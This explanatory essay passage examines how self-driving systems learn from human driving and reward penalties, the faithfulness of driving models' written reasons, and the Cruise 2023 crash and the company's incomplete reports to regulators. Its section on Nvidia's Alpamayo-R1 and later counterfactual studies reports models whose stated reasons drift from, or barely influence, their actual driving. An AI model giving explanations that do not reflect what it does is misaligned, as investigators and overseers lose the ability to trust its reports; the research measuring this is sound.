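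Most driving is uneventful, so instead of collecting everything, Tesla looks for what Elluswamy calls interesting data. He has described several ways of finding it. Engineers write triggers that save a clip when something specific happens. Small networks detect particular scenes, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road. Tesla also compares its model's predictions with what happened and keeps clips where the difference is large.

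A mismatch between the model's choice and the driver's doesn't show which was better. If the model would have braked for a cyclist and the driver swerved, the driver may have noticed a gap or may have panicked. Keeping the clip as an example to follow or as a warning therefore means judging whether the driver was right.

The weight engineers give each clip also affects what the network learns to do. Suppose that, in the invented emergencies, they find the 200 swerves more instructive than the 800 routine stops and count each swerve five times. Swerving then has a total weight of 1,000 and braking has 800, so a network that picks the most likely action will swerve into the oncoming lane, even though four in five drivers braked.

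Even a sensible rule can have this effect. Suppose Tesla keeps only the clips in which nobody got hit. With the running example's invented odds, braking misses the cyclist 10% of the time, and swerving misses everyone 20% of the time, assuming its two possible collisions never happen together. The rule would keep 80 of the 800 braking clips and 40 of the 200 swerves, raising the share of swerves from a fifth to a third. It would raise the share of whichever manoeuvre more often avoids hitting anyone, however severe that manoeuvre's collisions are when it fails.

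Interventions, when a supervising driver takes over from the software, require the same sort of judgement. Elluswamy showed a case in which an older version passed close to someone walking a dog, and the driver took control. Tesla recreated the scene in simulation and checked that a newer network left more room. Few people would object to that correction, but drivers also take over because the car is waiting too long behind a cyclist or keeping to a speed limit that other drivers ignore. If Tesla counted those interventions as corrections too, it would train the car to drive impatiently.

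Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers and a former self-driving engineer about some of the people who make these judgements. Hundreds of labellers in Utah watch clips, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. A separate group in Palo Alto, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Bad publicity also influenced what the network was trained on. Four former employees said that managers often started new projects because a news report or social-media post had shown the software making a mistake.

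Five of them said that clips regularly showed the cars speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One recalled cars going 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced a more aggressive setting called "Mad Max". Reuters relied on the employees' descriptions and did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. If the accounts are accurate, Tesla's staff noticed the speeding and decided that other problems mattered more, so learning from human drivers does not fully explain it. "Mad Max" also gives owners something like the "ethical knob" that philosophers had debated, since it lets them shorten their journeys by putting other people at greater risk.

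A car's speed affects whether it can stop before hitting a cyclist. The Belgian road-safety organisation Johanna.be tested Tesla's software around Brussels and found that it broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). In 55% of the zones, the car averaged 44 km/h (Landymore, 2026, *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*). With the delay and brakes of the running example, a car travelling at 44 km/h hits a cyclist 12 m ahead at 14 km/h, while a car travelling at 30 km/h stops about five metres short.

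The software also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver sometimes had to stop the manoeuvre. Otherwise it drove fairly courteously and often gave way to pedestrians and cyclists. The test doesn't establish that the software picked up these faults by copying impatient drivers. The car displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones, so it may instead have failed to apply the signs. EU governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve the system, according to ETSC.

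The values the network learns may also depend on which country's drivers it learns from. Elluswamy said in June that when Tesla first released the software in China, it had "literally zero China data". He meant this as praise for how well the network generalises, and the clips of it reversing along a narrow mountain road are impressive. But if driving data carry human values, the cars were driving among Chinese pedestrians with values learned from drivers elsewhere.

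### One second to choose

Elluswamy's argument holds only if how people drive reveals what they value. Real crashes are a poor test of this, because the record may show that a driver swerved but not whether she chose to. In virtual reality experiments, researchers can vary who is in danger and how long the driver has to decide.

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and the participant used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. There were 17 kinds of obstacle, including objects, animals, adults, children and groups. Participants had four seconds to decide in some rounds and one second in others.

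Some trials left one lane empty, so hitting anything was almost certainly a mistake. People made that mistake in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to decide, and in 12.0% when they had one. Their other choices were also less consistent with one second. Sütfeld and colleagues gave each obstacle a single number for how much people valued it, and predicted each choice from the difference between the two numbers. This model correctly predicted 91.6% of the four-second choices but only 80.8% of the one-second choices.

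In the slow rounds a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. The model converts the difference of 0.64 into a probability:

P(save the boy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.64)) ≈ 65%

Under time pressure, the range of scores shrank by half. If the gap between the boy and the man shrank in proportion, the probability would fall to 58%. People's choices had become noisier, and fitting a model to noisier choices produces weaker estimated preferences, even if people value children as much as before.

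Imitation can filter out some of this noise. If 12% of drivers hit an obstacle beside an empty lane by mistake, a network that takes the most likely action will use the empty lane every time, and will drive better than the people it learned from. But imitation doesn't correct mistakes that most people make, such as braking late. A network that copied their timing would hit the cyclist just as hard as they did, even if all of them wanted to stop.

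Mistakes can also be common enough to distort what the majority does. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, summarises a simulator study in which 32 drivers had two seconds to act in poor visibility. When drivers had to hit either five pedestrians or one, 43% hit the one. When they could avoid the five without hitting anyone, only 62.5% did. Each driver faced just one of these scenes, so the groups were small. But more than a third of the second group hit five people they could have avoided, which no ethical theory recommends. Eye-tracking showed that drivers glanced left and right less often during the critical moments, so many may not have seen that they could avoid everyone.

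When people have more time and a clearer view, their choices follow a pattern. In a 2019 experiment with 189 people, Faulhaber and colleagues found that drivers consistently saved the larger group and favoured the young over the old, even when it meant driving onto the pavement. Many were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five or more others. In another driving experiment with 189 people, about 70% sacrificed themselves to save between five and seven pedestrians, and they spared children over adults about 90% of the time. But results on self-sacrifice vary, and in a study of 15 people nobody chose it.

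None of these experiments closely matches the cyclist scenario. Sütfeld and colleagues' participants steered with a keyboard and couldn't brake, which is the first thing most drivers would want to do. Nobody was in real danger. The studies are better evidence of how time pressure affects choices than of how often real drivers brake or swerve.

### What people would stand by afterwards

People's considered views can differ a lot from their reflexes. In a virtual version of the footbridge case, 70% of participants pushed one person off the bridge to save five, while only 20% of people answering a written version approved of doing so. Pucci and Gagliardi report similar gaps in later experiments. Someone who wanted to teach a machine human values would have to decide whether to use people's reflexes or their considered views.

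The gap may be smaller for traffic. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written questions about similar crashes and found that people made largely the same choices in both. This is encouraging for learning values from behaviour, but the participants had time to understand the scene. Pucci and Gagliardi report that time pressure in the same research made participants less likely to minimise total harm. In a different experiment, on a virtual mountain road, people who had 5 seconds instead of 30 were more likely to sacrifice themselves, so quick decisions don't seem to reveal a single set of underlying values.

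Sütfeld and colleagues wanted the ethics of a self-driving car to match human decisions made in the same context, but they also saw the inconsistency of rushed decisions as a reason to let algorithms decide. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. The sensible way to do so is to have people decide in the same context but with time to think, and then have the car quickly carry out their choices. Fleet recordings can't supply these unhurried decisions because everyone in them had to decide at once.

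Choices people make calmly also need checking before they go into a car. Most participants spared children over adults, which German law would forbid a driverless car to do. Driving onto the pavement to save a larger group would break the German Ethics Commission's rules. A decision can be "aligned with what humans value", in Elluswamy's phrase, and still be unlawful or unfair to the person it harms.

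Tesla's training does include some considered judgments, such as when a labeller in Utah marks a clip as bad driving or an engineer decides that the car passed too close to someone walking a dog. Unlike the driver, these people can replay the scene and think about it. But they follow the company's priorities, which the former labellers say shifted with directives from engineers and from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. If a Tesla's driving reflects any considered values about whom to protect, a good part of them comes from these employees.

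Elluswamy's best evidence about cyclists is a clip from June 2026 in which people fooling around on bicycles suddenly fall into the path of an empty robotaxi. The car swerves around them, returns to its lane and carries on, and the rear camera shows that they are fine. The network handled this well, but the car had room to swerve. Tesla could test the harder case in its own simulator, which can already take a recorded scene and make another vehicle cut in front of the car. It could put a cyclist 12 m ahead and a car in the oncoming lane, run the scene a thousand times, and count how often the network swerves. Tesla is not known to have published such a test.

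## Waymo, Wayve and Nvidia: what is added to imitation

Tesla penalises collisions in simulation as well as copying human drivers, and other firms do much the same. Skilled drivers seldom crash, so recordings of them contain almost no examples of what a car should avoid. Penalties fill that gap, but to set them, engineers have to decide how bad it is to hit a cyclist compared with hitting an oncoming car, a question that imitation seemed to avoid.

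### Synthetic mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on the equivalent of 60 days of continuous expert driving. The network's input was a top-down map on which a separate perception system drew cars, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes. In simulation, a network trained only to imitate would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, even when there was room to go round.

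The team altered some recorded paths by moving the car up to half a metre off course and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drawing a smooth path back. Some altered paths ran into other road users, and the team kept these because the real recordings contained no collisions. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to weave.

The team also added a collision penalty to the training loss:

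L = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a point on the map, Obj is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere, and W and H are the map's width and height. The team switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples, so the model learned from only the penalties in those examples.

The final network crashed in two of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, while versions without the full set of changes crashed about half the time. But the final network matched recordings of human driving less closely than the network trained only to imitate. This supports Elluswamy's warning about judging a network against recordings.

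The penalty measures overlapping area, which gives odd results in an unavoidable crash. Each pixel on the map covers 20 cm, so a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide takes up about 214 pixels and a cyclist about 27. The penalty for driving right over a car can be eight times the penalty for driving right over a cyclist. The formula has no term for speed. Bansal and colleagues wanted only to prevent overlaps, but a penalty like this also ranks them when the network can't avoid one.

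### Rewards for keeping clear

Four years later another Waymo team added reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained a network to maximise a reward plus a weighted score for imitation. The collision part of the reward is:

R = min(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The car loses nothing if it stays at least a metre away, 0.8 points if it passes at 20 cm, and 1 point if it touches. A similar term penalises it for getting close to the edge of the road. As written, the formula covers only vehicles, although the team counted hitting any object as a failure.

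The table shows how often each kind of network had a collision or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of the scenes:

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitating in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
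| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes it did no better and drove about a tenth less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving less far. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe.

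They also classified the causes of 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the better imitator. Seven of the combined method's failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, while none of the imitator's did. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the reward has no term for lanes. Only the network's imitation of human drivers can keep it out of the oncoming lane when a cyclist appears.

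Waymo has described its recent training only in outline. In December 2025 it said one large foundation model underlies its driving software, its simulator and a "Critic" that looks for poor driving and supplies better alternatives for training. In February 2026 it introduced a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for events its cars have almost never encountered. Waymo does not appear to have published how the Critic compares hitting a cyclist with hitting a car.

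### What a penalty makes the car do

The table applies three penalties to the first set of invented odds in the running example. Braking carries a 90% chance of hitting the cyclist, while swerving carries a 60% chance of a head-on crash and a 20% chance of hitting the cyclist. The last penalty uses the sum of the risks of serious injury to the cyclist, the oncoming driver and the passenger, taken from the Munich planner's example.

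| Penalty | Brake in lane | Swerve left | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for any collision | 9 | 8 | Swerves |
| 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for a cyclist | 13.5 | 9 | Swerves |
| 100 for each expected serious injury | 27 | 36 | Brakes |

A flat penalty treats hitting the cyclist at 23 km/h and crashing head-on as equally bad, so the car picks whichever manoeuvre is less likely to hit anything. A larger penalty for hitting cyclists makes the car even more likely to swerve towards the oncoming driver. Only the penalty based on injury accounts for how much braking reduces the force of the collision.

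Firms do use flat penalties. The reward for Nvidia's driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) includes a yes-or-no term for collisions, alongside terms for staying close to the human driver's path and for a smooth ride. If the recordings show drivers braking for cyclists who appear this late, staying close to the human path might keep the car in its lane. But Lu and colleagues explain that their network relies mainly on the reward in situations that the recordings don't cover. An engineer's choice of penalty therefore matters most in rare emergencies, where there is the least human driving to copy.

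University researchers have tried putting injury into the training. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the 10 and 15 points in the table's second row as part of an ordinary driving reward. They then added a separate cost based on the Munich planner's formulas. Training maximises:

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ rises during training while the average cost is above the limit. For the cyclist, those formulas gave a cost of 0.57 for braking and 0.72 for swerving. If this were the car's only decision, braking would score −13.5 − 0.57λ and swerving −9 − 0.72λ, leaving out the limit, which is the same for both. The car would swerve if λ were below 30 and brake if it were above. Engineers choose the limit but training sets λ, so they can't tell from the formula alone whether the car will brake or swerve.

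A limit on the average cost also does little about rare events. If one drive in 10,000 includes such an emergency, swerving instead of braking raises the average cost by 0.000015, and the strictest limit Li and Okhrin tried was 0.6. They noticed a version of this problem in training, where the cost was close to zero at most moments. The network learned little from it until they made training revisit the most informative moments, including rare high-risk ones.

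The study tested the result on 75 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. At the strictest limit, the risk to other road users averaged 0.40 with no risk cost, 0.10 when the cost counted only the car's own risk, and 0.07 when it counted everyone's. The difference between the last two averages is small compared with how much risk varied from scene to scene, so the study is better evidence for including injury risk than for also counting other people's.

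In one scene, a cyclist was ahead on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The network with no risk cost overtook with very little room, while the one that counted everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist. However, the training estimated risks to cyclists and pedestrians from the paths they later took, with some random error added, and a real car can't know those paths in advance.

### Who picks the crashes

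Simulated crashes usually start from real recordings. Lu and colleagues replayed ten-second clips with the trained network driving the car, while everyone else moved exactly as they had in the recording. If the network swerves, an oncoming driver doesn't brake in response, though a real one probably would, and a cyclist doesn't stop or turn back. This kind of training probably makes some swerves look more dangerous than they are, and it can't teach the car how people respond to its movements.

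The network also has to be trained on enough emergencies, so Waymo's researchers used a second model to find difficult clips. They trained this model to predict whether Waymo's planner would crash or nearly crash when it drove a clip in simulation, using about 86,000 clips that people had labelled with the planner's results. Training the network on only the hardest tenth of clips makes any emergency in that tenth ten times as common in the training data.

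So what the labellers count as a near miss affects what the network is trained on. Suppose the planner swerves round the cyclist and an oncoming driver has only just enough room. Similar scenes go into the training set if the labellers call that a near miss, but may stay out if they call it a good save, in which case nothing in training discourages the swerve.

A firm can't train on emergencies alone. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes, the failure rate in the hardest test scenes rose from 5.8% to 7.7% for the network that imitated recordings, and from 2.6% to 3.6% for the combined method. The networks evidently learned something from ordinary driving that they needed in emergencies.

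Tesla generates its scenes with a network that produces the video the car's cameras would record after each steering or pedal command. In the recreated scene with the dog walker, the simulator left out a stop sign, and Elluswamy said this was "not the important detail". He was right in that case, because the test was about how much room the car left. But if a simulator left the oncoming car out of the cyclist's scene, the driving network would learn to swerve.

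### Cars that give reasons

Some companies train their models to explain driving decisions in words, which might show what factors affected those decisions. Wayve, a London firm, asked its drivers to comment aloud while driving and used their comments to train LINGO-1, which it introduced in 2023. LINGO-1 only commented on the driving, but LINGO-2, introduced in 2024, also drove the car. Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure how well LINGO-2's explanations matched its decisions.

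Wayve's researchers also published LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes that other firms now use. The language model behind Alpamayo-R1 scored 66.2% on it, compared with 59.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. LingoQA tests how well a model understands a scene, and a model can score well even if its answers have no connection to how it drives.

Alpamayo-R1 writes a short reason for its driving decision, then produces a path for the next six seconds. Nvidia trained it on 700,000 clips labelled with a driving decision and its causes. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people checked or wrote roughly a tenth. GPT-5 used the two seconds before each decision to infer the causes, and the next six seconds to determine what the driver did. Most of Nvidia's text therefore consists of a model's guesses about why drivers acted as they did, whereas Wayve's came from drivers talking as they drove.

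Labellers had to pick decisions from a fixed list, such as yielding, keeping to the lane or nudging left. This makes the labels much clearer than free text, which tended towards advice like being cautious. But the list has no entry for accepting one collision to avoid another. In the cyclist's case, the model could write that it was yielding to a cyclist, which would be true but omit the oncoming driver. Nvidia's human labellers also discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving, which probably removed some emergencies in which drivers had to choose between collisions.

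Writing the reason also takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 needs to produce a path. If those 70 milliseconds were added to the running example's 0.3 s delay, the car would travel another 0.9 m before braking and hit the cyclist at 26 km/h instead of 23.

Nvidia measures agreement between reason and action with a simple rule. Software converts the planned path into basic moves, such as slowing down or steering left, and extracts the intended moves from the text. The model gets 1 point if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't. The table shows what happened when Nvidia used that score and others as rewards for a small version of the model:

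| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement with the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good reasoning, its explanations improved but matched its driving less often. Anyone who judged the model by its text would have thought it had improved in every respect. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving fixed the mismatch but did not improve safety. Close encounters fell sharply only when Nvidia penalised unsafe paths directly.

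### Whether the reason moves the car

A model can earn the agreement reward by changing either its driving or its stated reasons to match the other. Nvidia's model changed its driving somewhat, since its paths also moved closer to the human driver's. But *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) warns that a matching reason may still be an explanation after the fact. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text.

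Researchers can test for this by changing the reason and seeing whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. It compared the effect of rewriting a model's reason to call for a different manoeuvre, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", with the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewrite moved the path an average of 0.64 m more than the paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m.

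They also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. This test can miss agreement, because the team judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left round a parked van and then returns to its lane may end up on either side of its starting line. Nvidia's agreement score takes account of moves along the way, which is one possible reason its figures are so much higher.

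The research model AutoVLA seems to need a written reason but hardly uses its content. Its driving matched its stated reason in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. But replacing that reason with one from a different scene moved its path only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, while deleting the text moved the path by 45 cm. In tests of two other models, *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that ORION's reasons matched its driving well but had no effect on it, while Alpamayo-1.5's reasons matched poorly but did affect its driving.

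So agreement is poor evidence of cause. Both studies found that Alpamayo-1.5's words influence its path, so they are closer than they first appear. Manalu and colleagues add that the influence is modest, which means an investigator can't treat the text as the reason the car acted. Modest influence isn't a fault in itself, since a car that followed its own text and ignored its cameras would be dangerous.

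Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. The models stopped mentioning it, which suggests that the text does depend on the images. In some scenes, though, the path stayed much the same even though the new reason required a different manoeuvre. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, asked 13 models what was causing the car's behaviour and what would change it. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, but models that answered well were no better than the others at adjusting their paths to hypothetical changes in the scene.

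The same methods would work in the cyclist example. Suppose a model brakes and writes that it can't swerve because of the oncoming car. Researchers could erase that car from the images and see whether the model steers left once there is room to pass. If it still brakes in its lane, the oncoming car probably wasn't why it didn't swerve. Neither Nvidia nor Wayve is known to have published such a test for an unavoidable crash.

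Training might make a planner's explanations more faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner whose reward gives equal weight to an accurate path, a well-formed explanation and a score for faithfulness. A separate model supplies that score, so the reward depends on how well that model judges which explanations are faithful.

Tesla may not have its cars write reasons at all. Elluswamy said in February 2026 that engineers can attach reasoning to the network during training and "detach it" when the car drives, keeping it for debugging or leaving it implicit. This avoids the delay, and the reasoning may still have improved the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version trained without reasons. But if a car driving with the reasoning detached hit the cyclist, it would have recorded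 no reason at the time. Tesla's engineers could run the recording through the network again with the reasoning attached, but this would give investigators an explanation written after the crash.

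## Cruise in San Francisco: what regulators were told about one crash

Investigators often depend on a car's maker for both the recording of a crash and an explanation of it. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise told journalists that the car had stopped at once, and did not mention the dragging in its first briefings to regulators. In January 2024, Cruise released two reports it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on what the car did and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company told people about the crash (Cruise, 2024).

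### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Both set off when it turned green, and a woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The table counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her. The figures come from Exponent, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged them into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

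| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead of it | 30 km/h |
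| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi could have kept going for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to stop. It stopped sooner because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

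### How much of the first collision was unavoidable

Cruise wrote in its own summary that the car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent said only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It calculated that the car could have missed her if it had requested braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 s before the impact. The car requested braking about half a second later.

No real system responds instantly, but a faster response would have helped a lot. With the 0.3 s delay and the brakes of the car in the cyclist example, the robotaxi would have had 4.08 m left for braking from 8.22 m/s:

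v² = 8.22² − (2 × 8 × 4.08) = 2.3, and v ≈ 1.5 m/s

That is about 5 km/h, compared with the actual speed of 30 km/h. Once she had landed, the car could hardly have avoided some contact, but it could have avoided hitting her at nearly full speed.

A human driver would probably have done no better. Exponent estimated that drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 s to react even to an expected hazard, so a human would have hit her before braking. For the first collision, the robotaxi would therefore have passed a comparison with an attentive driver, like the one Waymo uses, if the comparison started when she landed.

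The software could have responded earlier. Its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. Exponent thought the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had responded to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which put the last moment for braking two seconds after that collision. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman argues that a pedestrian landing in another lane after a crash is quite foreseeable.

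He also criticises the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, and thinks it may have broken California law. That is debatable, because the law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect them. The safety criticism is stronger because, as with the cyclist, a slower approach would have given the car more time to react when something unexpected happened.

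### A rule for after the crash

Cruise's software decided how to respond to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and which part of the car was struck. After a frontal collision like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. After some side collisions, it would instead pull over to the outermost lane.

Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software registered her as beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

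The software's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Its mistake was misjudging where she was. The rule therefore allowed a car that might have just hit a person to drive off on its own, and this one did so a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote operators in Arizona connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

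There are good reasons to move a stopped car out of traffic, since another vehicle might hit it or it might block an ambulance. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which it defines as a low-risk state that a car resorts to when its systems fail. San Francisco's emergency services had also complained for months about robotaxis blocking streets. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led to the immediate pull-over, though the public reports don't confirm it. Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over, but the published version blacks out its findings.

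An example with invented numbers shows when such a rule makes sense. Suppose staying in the lane brings a 2% chance of a second crash with a severity of 10, for an expected harm of 0.2. If dragging someone has a severity of 100, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 500. After a scrape with a parked van, the chance is almost certainly that low. Now suppose the software reports that the car has hit a person with its side. If one in a hundred such reports is wrong, and half of the wrong ones leave someone under the car, the chance is 1 in 200. The expected harm of pulling over is then 0.5, compared with 0.2 for staying in the lane, so software that is right 99% of the time would still be too unreliable for this rule.

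Waiting a few seconds for a remote operator would avoid most of this problem, because a second crash is unlikely in that time. Koopman recommends waiting after any detected collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving.

Whoever wrote Cruise's rule decided in advance how much risk a person under the car should bear to keep the road clear for everyone else. No outside body seems to have examined that decision before the crash. California's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't mention people who might be trapped, and most published work on crash ethics deals with the seconds before an impact. But any approach that has a car brake for the cyclist in its lane also needs a rule for what the car does after the impact, because the car travels another 2.5 m after reaching the cyclist, who may be underneath when it stops.

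### What Cruise told people

Early media reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its managers focused on correcting the story. Just after midnight, its communications staff, who didn't yet know that the car had dragged the woman, drafted a line for journalists saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

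At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 employees, including senior managers, had heard this before the first official briefings that morning.

| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | What it provided later |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that left out the dragging, and the "complete stop" line | A blog post describing the dragging (24 October) |
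| NHTSA, the federal regulator | A briefing in which the video failed, then the full video, then a written report without the dragging | A written report that included it (3 November) |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A briefing that didn't mention the dragging, with a video whose content the two sides dispute | The full video (13 October) |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that didn't mention the dragging | The full video, with a text that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging (19 October) |
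| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, and confirmation of the movement when officials asked | |

Cruise planned to play the video at the briefings and let it "speak for itself". Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue", and staff had an answer ready in case anyone asked. Whether an agency found out about the movement that day depended largely on how well the video played over the call. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody at NHTSA or the DMV asked about the movement. City officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon and noticed the movement at once.

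The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the whole video. A forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't determine whether the whole video was played.

Cruise's treatment of the press is harder to excuse. On the morning of 3 October, senior managers discussed correcting the public statement and decided against it. Staff kept giving journalists the "complete stop" account into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to answer.

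### What the law firm concluded

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It said Cruise should have described the dragging in every meeting, whether or not the video played. But it found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It argued in part that Cruise would hardly have tried to hide from the DMV a video it sent to NHTSA the same day.

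That argument is reasonable for the briefings, but it doesn't explain the written reports. NHTSA required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both the report it filed within a day and the one due after ten days. A paralegal prepared both, and senior staff approved a draft of the first. Cruise included the dragging in the third report after General Motors urged it to.

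In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. A company may settle a charge to avoid a trial, so this doesn't prove what any particular employee intended. Still, it is in some tension with the finding of the inquiry Cruise paid for.

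The investigators also did not interview regulators, and some contractors who had dealt with the crash declined to talk or never replied. The safety of Cruise's cars was outside the inquiry's scope. General Motors was also a client. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible.

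Even so, these reports provide much of the most damaging evidence about Cruise, including the preparatory notes and the decision not to correct the press statement. A company's own inquiry can be very useful when investigators can read its messages and the company publishes the results. But Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel only on 25 October, the day after it lost its permits. Until then, outsiders had mainly the facts Cruise selected and a video whose importance they had to work out for themselves.

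### Permits, penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It gave two reasons: the car's behaviour raised doubts about how other Cruise cars would respond to pedestrians, and the omission had made it harder for the agency to judge the cars' safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. It said its new software would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

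Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman notes that the injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. To settle its case with the Public Utilities Commission, Cruise offered $75,000 and more detailed data on collisions and on when its cars resort to a minimal risk condition.

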